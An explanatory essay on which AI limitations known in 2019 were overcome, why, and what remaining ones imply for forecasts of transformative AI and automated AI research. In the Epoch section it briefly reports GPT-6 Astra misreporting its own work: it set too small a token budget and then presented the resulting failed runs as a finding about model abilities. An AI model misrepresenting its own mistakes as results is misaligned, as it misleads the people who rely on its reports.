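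Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly, with the greatest improvement on verifiable tasks. As evidence of the gap, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

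The research group Epoch AI has tested models on open-ended work by giving them jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a chart. Epoch grades the results against the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. (This 65% is a share of requirements, so it is unrelated to the share of usable tasks in the MIT study.)

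The models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at jobs that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Epoch had to drop the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

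Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious handicap when no program can be used to check which is better. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly judged that Fable 5.2's remaining gaps were no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts.

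These results fit the idea that models improve most where they get automatic feedback, but they do not isolate the effect of feedback. Coding also differs from research planning in other ways, including how many examples are available online. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score on open-ended work also rose, from 65% to 82% in about three weeks. The gap between coding and open-ended work could still be widening while both improve, but nobody has measured them on a common scale.

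This explanation is harder to apply to research on AI training methods, where a program can measure whether a new method works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The published method, developed by human researchers, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

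The price of each experiment may partly explain this result. A proof checker can test thousands of attempts for the cost of one training run, so for the same money a model gets much less feedback on a new training method than on a proof. The result could also mean that the models lacked good ideas.

Adversarial examples are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A program can check instantly whether an attack has fooled an image network, and developers have used that feedback in training for years without making the networks secure. Fluent writing is the opposite exception, since it improved enormously before any program could grade an essay. Pretraining does provide automatic feedback on every predicted word, but if that counts, so does almost any training on recorded data, including training robots to copy people. The explanation would then do little to distinguish the limitations that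 gave way from those that persisted.

### Moravec's paradox

The oldest of the four explanations is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that control the senses and movement encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it easy to pick up a cup because their brains evolved to do the difficult calculations without their awareness. They find algebra hard because they are bad at it, which does not mean that it is hard for a machine.

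Robot hands and mathematical proofs both fit this pattern, as does an example from *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at marking every cat in a photograph. Erdil uses the paradox to estimate how hard various jobs would be to automate. But Erdil claims only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI, which is a weaker claim than the popular version of the paradox. If Erdil is right, a forecaster can infer almost nothing from the fact that people find a task easy. That fact would help predict what AI will find hard only if the relationship were inverse.

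The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he attributes its apparent success to the tasks that AI researchers choose to discuss. Suppose there are 400 tasks:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 100 (noughts and crosses) | 100 (playing football) |
| **Hard for people** | 100 (searching the web) | 100 (picking hit songs) |

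A task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI here, because half the tasks in each row are easy for AI. But researchers rarely write papers about programs that play noughts and crosses or work on problems that seem hopeless. If people discuss only the other 200 tasks, which are easy for people or AI but not both, every example fits Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* offers the related explanation that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. Its examples of problems that are hard for both people and computers include protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved in 2020 by learning from about 170,000 known structures.

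Narayanan's strongest counterexample to Moravec's paradox is object recognition. Vision is a very old skill in animals, and people cited computers' difficulty with it as evidence for the paradox until deep learning brought sudden improvement around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not yet combined them with graphics chips. The timing therefore depended on hardware, and no one could have predicted it from the evolutionary age of vision alone.

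Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. In an open-ended field such as law, reasoning depends on common sense and real-world knowledge, and no program can give instant feedback on millions of legal arguments. On this account, the difficulty of a skill for machines depends on the availability of data and automatic checking rather than on how long ago the skill evolved. This explains why models can prove theorems while still misjudging their own experiments. It also means that slow progress in robotics could end as abruptly as slow progress in vision did.

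### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known general forecast of 2019, which is not one of the four explanations, came from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use more computation. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but progress then levels off and a simpler method overtakes theirs once computers become cheap enough.

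The essay's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves, including the one that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, outperformed programs built on hand-crafted human knowledge. Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that seemed able to use any amount of computation.

That was a good forecast of how the limitations would give way. Most of the progress came from larger pretraining and reinforcement learning, and from letting models reason for longer, which often amounts to searching for an answer. Critics such as Marcus had expected machines to need very different tools. Models can now split up long tasks themselves, whereas people first had to split up the SCAN commands by hand.

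But Sutton also wanted systems "that can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. Language models acquired most of their abilities from text in which people had written down their discoveries. Their success supports Sutton's advice about methods, because nobody programmed that knowledge in. But it also depended on human knowledge that more computation could not have created.

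The essay also gives no way to predict which limitations will give way first. Cheaper computation is available to every field, so it cannot by itself explain why AI writing improved so much sooner than robotic dishwashing. A robot developer who buys ten times as many chips still has the same number of recordings to train on, unless a simulator can generate more. In Go, one of Sutton's examples, search and learning produced superhuman play but left a weakness that amateurs can exploit.

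*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* objects that all of Sutton's examples have a clear right answer, whereas a team of data scientists in car financing struggled to decide what their program should predict. A reader commented that language as a whole is much less tidy than chess, and the fluency of later models suggests that the essay's objection went too far. The objection applies better to Epoch's tasks, where much of the work is deciding what counts as a good research plan.

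### Sorting the list in 2019

Someone in 2019 could have used each of the four explanations to predict which limitations would prove easy or hard to overcome. This is roughly how they would have done on six of the main ones:

| Limitation | Outcome by 2026 | Data | Worst case | Feedback | Moravec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense in words | Gave way | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Fluent writing | Gave way | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy |
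| Finding proofs | Gave way | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Adversarial examples | Persisted | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Robotic manipulation | Partly gave way, late | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Continual learning | Persisted | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct predictions** | | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

Moravec's paradox does best, getting five of the six limitations right if manipulation counts as hard, but this is weak evidence. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least five right 11% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such people would do so is 37%. The paradox is also right about adversarial examples partly by luck, because the same weakness appears in Go, a game only a few thousand years old.

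Several of these predictions are easier to make now than they were in 2019. People rarely state common-sense knowledge, so a careful forecaster might have expected text to contain too little of it. GPT-2's score on the Winograd sentences that year was a hint that text contained more than expected, but nobody could be sure that larger models would catch up with people. A forecaster might also have expected proofs to be hard because one wrong step invalidates them, without realising how much a proof checker would help.

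A rule that combines the explanations works better. Under this rule, a limitation gives way when developers have either plentiful examples or easy automatic checks, and nobody is searching for the model's failures. The rule fits all six cases, but that proves little, since anyone who already knows the outcomes can find a rule that fits six cases. The evidence behind each part of it was available in 2019. Researchers had published strong attacks on image networks, Go programs had shown what easy automatic checking could do, and Google's robot arms had needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn to grasp. Cremer's experts had access to all of this and still disagreed about whether more data and computing power would produce reasoning and planning.

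Even the combined rule gives only a yes or a no, and 20 of the 33 scorable entries on Cremer's list ended up in between. For those, a forecaster would also have had to predict the error rate and decide how many steps a useful job would take. A model that gets 99% of steps right has overcome a limitation for someone who wants one answer, but it will fail almost two-thirds of the time on a job that needs a hundred correct steps in a row.

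## What does a known limitation say about when transformative AI will arrive?

People who doubt that transformative AI is close often point to something that current systems cannot do. One forum post in 2025, for example, cited o3's very low score on Chollet's second set of puzzles. A newer model has since solved nearly all of those puzzles.

The argument holds only if transformative AI requires the missing ability and that ability stays missing for a long time. The forum post was wrong about the second premise. Similar arguments can also be wrong about the first, because a technology can replace another without matching all of its abilities, as cars replaced horses without being able to jump fences.

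### Does transformative AI need the missing ability?

The answer depends partly on how advanced AI is defined. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By that definition every limitation matters, because a machine that can't tie shoelaces doesn't qualify. Transformative AI could arrive with some limitations unsolved, because it only has to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and steam engines did that while people still did most jobs by hand.

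It also depends on which work AI takes over first. AI could spread through the economy job by job, or it could automate AI research first and produce better systems that then learn the other jobs. Starting with research requires fewer abilities:

| Limitation | For automating AI research | For automating most of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot hands | Minor while people build the data centres | Serious in construction, nursing and repairs |
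| Vulnerability to attack | Minor inside a company's own systems | Serious wherever strangers can send the system messages |
| Failure in unfamiliar conditions | Serious, because research is about new things | Serious where mistakes injure people |
| No lasting learning on the job | Unclear, because written notes may be enough | Serious in most skilled jobs, unless retraining is cheap |
| Poor judgement of open-ended work | Serious when choosing what to try | Serious in management, design and law |

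Even in the wider economy, a machine may not need the ability that people use to do a job. Robot hands still wash dishes badly, but dishwashers took over the chore because engineers redesigned it around jets of hot water.

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research will be among the first kinds of work to be automated, and treats mathematics as a preview. Models now solve many well-defined mathematical problems, though the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that they can come up with powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value many conjectures mainly for the ideas a proof might lead to, whereas an AI company wants any recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Trying thousands of modest ideas would therefore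 be more useful in AI than in mathematics.

There is some evidence that this has begun. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

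"Well-scoped" is an important qualification, since models fell far short of human researchers when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Experiments also take time and computing power, however quickly a model thinks. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of research by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, research speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that factor only to 5, because the other fifth of the work would take as long as before. So a limitation can slow automated research without preventing it. The formula is too pessimistic if researchers can change the mix of work, for example by relying more on AI reasoning and running fewer expensive experiments.

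Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can carry progress very far. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips will keep finding better ways to use them and achieve perhaps ten years of progress in six months. If Erdil is right and progress also needs many more chips, it will also depend on how fast people or robots can build factories and power stations.

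### What researchers predicted in 2016

The second premise requires someone to judge how long a limitation will last. The best record of such judgements is a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

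The researchers also estimated when each of 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in 2023. These are some of the median dates:

| Milestone | Survey | Median date | Outcome by late 2026 |
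|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs in readable Python | 2016 | 2024 | Reached in 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2016 | 2026 | Reached in 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Reached about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | Proofs reached, choice of theorems doubtful |
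| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached at that speed |

The language forecasts were a few years too late, the laundry forecast is already more than four years too early, and the mathematics forecasts were decades too late. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90.

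The forecasts had looked better a few years earlier. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Levermore also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea which milestones would come first. Even then, AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

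A repeat of the survey in 2022 produced much worse forecasts. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the researchers expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, by the judges' count, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

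Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, and would give much the same number whenever they were asked. In both surveys, people gave about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for middling ones, and several decades for hard ones. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if people had specific dates in mind, and moved six years later if they had judged only by how hard a task sounded.

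In 2023 the researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence to 2047, from 2060 a year before. They still got the order of tasks wrong. They expected AI to take 17 years to wire a new house, 19 to write a good machine-learning paper and 27 to solve a famous mathematical problem, but the mathematical problem took less than three. Asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. Few of them would have seen electricians' work up close, so they may have known more about what made their own jobs difficult.

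The wording of survey questions changed researchers' forecasts as much as a year of rapid progress did. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues found a wider gap between forecasts for automating all occupations (median 2116) and all tasks (median 2047). They don't know why, but the occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind, which could make forecasts more realistic or make every obstacle seem to need its own solution.

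### Why solved benchmarks give a flattering picture

The fact that systems have solved so many benchmarks also doesn't show that limitations seldom last, because researchers prefer to build benchmarks from problems that look hard but within reach. They rarely build a test on which every system will score zero for thirty years, since it would be useless for comparing systems.

Suppose there are 100 limitations, 40 that models will overcome within three years and 60 that will last for decades. Researchers build one benchmark for each of 30 limitations in the first group and five in the second. Three years later, models have beaten 30 of the 35 benchmarks, or 86%, but have overcome only 40% of the limitations.

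The survey milestones probably have the same bias, because Grace and colleagues developed their questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers, and respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years. Cremer's list should have less of this bias, since she asked experts what deep learning would never be able to do. Only 8 of its 33 scorable entries fully gave way, while models have reached human scores on nearly all the well-known language benchmarks of 2018 and 2019.

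Lists of current failures have the opposite bias. Critics replace each failure that models overcome with a new one, so the list stays about the same length however much has changed. Since anyone could have named ten things AI could not do in 2019 and could still name ten now, the existence of such a list is no evidence about how much is left to overcome.

### Ten obstacles

How long a set of limitations will last depends heavily on whether they share a cause. Suppose transformative AI requires overcoming ten obstacles, and each has a 10% chance of being overcome in any year that it remains, so the average wait for each one is 10 years.

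If they fall independently, the first goes after one year on average, because any of the ten will do. The second takes another 10/9 of a year, the third 10/8, and so on until the last, which takes 10 years by itself. The expected total is

$$10\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 29 \text{ years}$$

If one cause removes all ten at once, the expected wait is only 10 years. Other assumptions give other answers:

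| Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Ten independent obstacles | 29 years |
| One cause removes seven, and three fall independently | 21 years |
| One cause removes all ten | 10 years |
| One cause removes nine, and the tenth falls at 2% a year | 52 years |

With ten independent obstacles, half are gone after about six and a half years, but the other half take nearly 23 more years. A straight-line extrapolation from the early progress would put the finish in year 13. The last row of the table shows that a single persistent obstacle can determine the arrival date, however quickly the others disappear, provided that transformative AI requires its removal.

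Scale was a partly shared cause of progress, because the same pretraining improved abilities as different as writing and recognising unusual photographs. Reinforcement learning with longer reasoning then improved performance on both puzzles and proofs. A forecaster in 2019 who expected each limitation to need a separate breakthrough would have been far too pessimistic about these abilities. But neither scale nor reinforcement learning did much to reduce forgetting, and larger pretraining did little against adversarial examples, so a forecaster who expected scale to remove every limitation would also have been wrong.

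When limitations share a cause, success on one is also a reason to expect progress on the others. When GPT-2 began to answer Winograd questions, people had reason to expect progress on other problems for which text contained the missing knowledge, but hardly any reason to expect better robot hands.

### Looking for milestones that unlock others

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding such connections in advance. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, draw arrows from each milestone to the others it would help to reach, and look for those with many arrows leading out. The paper calls these milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The map at least gives people specific connections to debate, whereas surveys that ask for dates, Cremer and Whittlestone argue, show how much experts disagree but not why, or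 what would change their minds.

One canary in their example map for human-level AI was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They thought it would unlock three other abilities: continual learning, learning from changing data, and revising old conclusions. Models have made only partial progress on flexible memory and haven't fully achieved any of the other three. These outcomes are consistent with the map but don't test it. Testing it properly would require a model whose flexible memory clearly worked, to see whether the other abilities followed.

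The method depends on what the experts think to include. A map made up only of abilities would have left out the most important shared cause of progress over the past seven years, the scale of training, because scale is an input and not an ability.

### The cost of scale

If so many abilities depend on scale, a limit to scale would delay all of them. Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that such a limit was close. In theory, they wrote, the computation needed grows at least as the fourth power of the improvement in performance. In a 2021 article, they estimated that in practice it grows as the ninth power or more. At the ninth power, halving a network's errors takes 512 (2⁹) times the computation. They concluded that progress along the same lines would soon become economically and environmentally unsustainable.

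Their arithmetic has held up fairly well for the kind of test they studied. The best ImageNet network of 2020 got 11.5% of photographs wrong, and the best in Bunzel's comparison still gets 9% wrong, though mistakes in the official labels account for some of that. But their paper was a poor guide to progress in AI overall, which did not stall. Small reductions in a language model's loss brought valuable new abilities, and companies were willing to pay far more for them than anyone had paid for ImageNet scores. Developers also found more efficient methods, which Thompson and colleagues had said the field would need.

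### Forecasters who changed their minds

Irpan, who described the failures of reinforcement learning in 2018, has since moved towards earlier dates. The forecasts concern AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, and Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024) summarises the latest revision:

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
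|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

According to the summary, Irpan had become more confident that many problems which seem hard will disappear as models grow. Yet only the early end of the forecast moved much. The date for a 10% chance came forward by 17 years in all and the median by five, while the date for a 90% chance did not change. This pattern is reasonable for someone unsure whether the remaining obstacles share a cause. If they do, all of them could disappear soon; otherwise, the last could take decades.

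Patel's forecast moved further and faster. In June 2025 Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, said that if AI progress stopped then, the existing models would not transform the economy more than the internet had, largely because they could not keep learning on the job. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

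In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack certain learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel mainly revised the first premise, and now thinks that AI research can go ahead without those abilities and that automated research will then supply them.

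Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. Patel notes that the two agree the difference is not huge and that either figure warrants serious preparation. Patel's 2030 is earlier than Erdil's 2040 partly because they are dates for different events. An AI could match every expert's knowledge and judgement years before robots could do every job. Erdil expects robots to be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, almost six years later than the researchers predicted in 2016.

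### Do the remaining limitations justify a later date?

The limitations that remain may well be harder to overcome than the ones that have gone. Suppose that half of the limitations known in 2019 were easy, each being overcome at a rate of 30% a year, and half were hard, at a rate of 3% a year. After seven years, about 12% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones would remain, so 87% of the remaining limitations would be hard. Success on the easy ones would then be a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

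Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and about adversarial examples since 2013. Both have persisted despite enormous increases in scale and much work aimed directly at them. Some of the remaining weaknesses may also keep models from automating the research needed to fix them. If AI research requires good judgement of open-ended work and lasting learning from experience, models that lack these abilities cannot automate it.

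Kokotajlo replies that the rates will not stay constant. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that limitations such as models' need for so much data will "melt away" as progress accelerates. The argument only requires models to do enough of a human researcher's work to speed up research considerably. Progress in mathematics is also a reason to distrust impressions of which limitations are stubborn. In 2016, proving publishable theorems had the most distant forecast date of all 32 milestones, but AI reached it before the laundry milestone.

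Recent track records give this side some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. The general public, AI experts and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had all expected slower progress. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario placed a year away would take about 16 months. However, these comparisons cover what forecasters can measure, which is where models have improved most.

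How long a limitation has lasted is informative only if people were trying hard to remove it. By that standard, vulnerability to attack looks hard to fix. Robotic manipulation is less clear, because robots had little varied training data until recently and their scores have begun to rise faster. Judgement of open-ended work has hardly any record, since Epoch AI began testing it systematically only in 2026, and the best score is already rising.

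The case for a later date is therefore strong for automating the whole economy, which needs dexterous robots and systems that strangers cannot easily trick. It is much weaker for automating AI research, where the main obstacles are less well understood and may not last. One can consistently expect that models will do most AI research by 2030 and that people will still do much of the world's physical work in 2040. Someone who rejects that combination has to explain why the improved AI would quickly solve robotics, or why AI research can't be automated before the rest of the economy.

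### Questions to ask of a newly reported limitation

Reports of new limitations appear every week, and a few questions help in judging what each one implies about dates:

1. **Which work needs the ability?** A weakness that affects AI research has different consequences from one that affects only plumbing.
2. **Is there a way round it?** A tool, a human helper or a redesigned job may be enough.
3. **What did the researchers test?** The model may be a year old, and its developer's own software may bring out abilities that a standard setup misses.
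4. **How do people do on the same test?** Some failures that look absurd are common among people too.
5. **Does the score improve with model size, longer reasoning or more varied data?** A low score that is rising quickly matters less than a higher one that has stopped.
6. **How hard has anyone tried to fix it?** Ten years of failed attempts are much better evidence than ten years of neglect.
7. **Does it share a cause with something that has already given way?** If it does, the same remedy may work again.

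Models' inability to count long strings of identical items implies almost nothing about when transformative AI will arrive. The weakness looks stubborn, since extra reasoning did not help the typical model. But hardly any work depends on such counting, a simple program can usually do it, and few developers have had a reason to fix the weakness.

Models' preference for their own work over better work by people is a more serious limitation. Research depends on telling good results from bad ones, and if a person has to do that, much of the saving from automation is lost. If the preference persisted through several generations of models while developers tried hard to correct it, that would be a good reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later.
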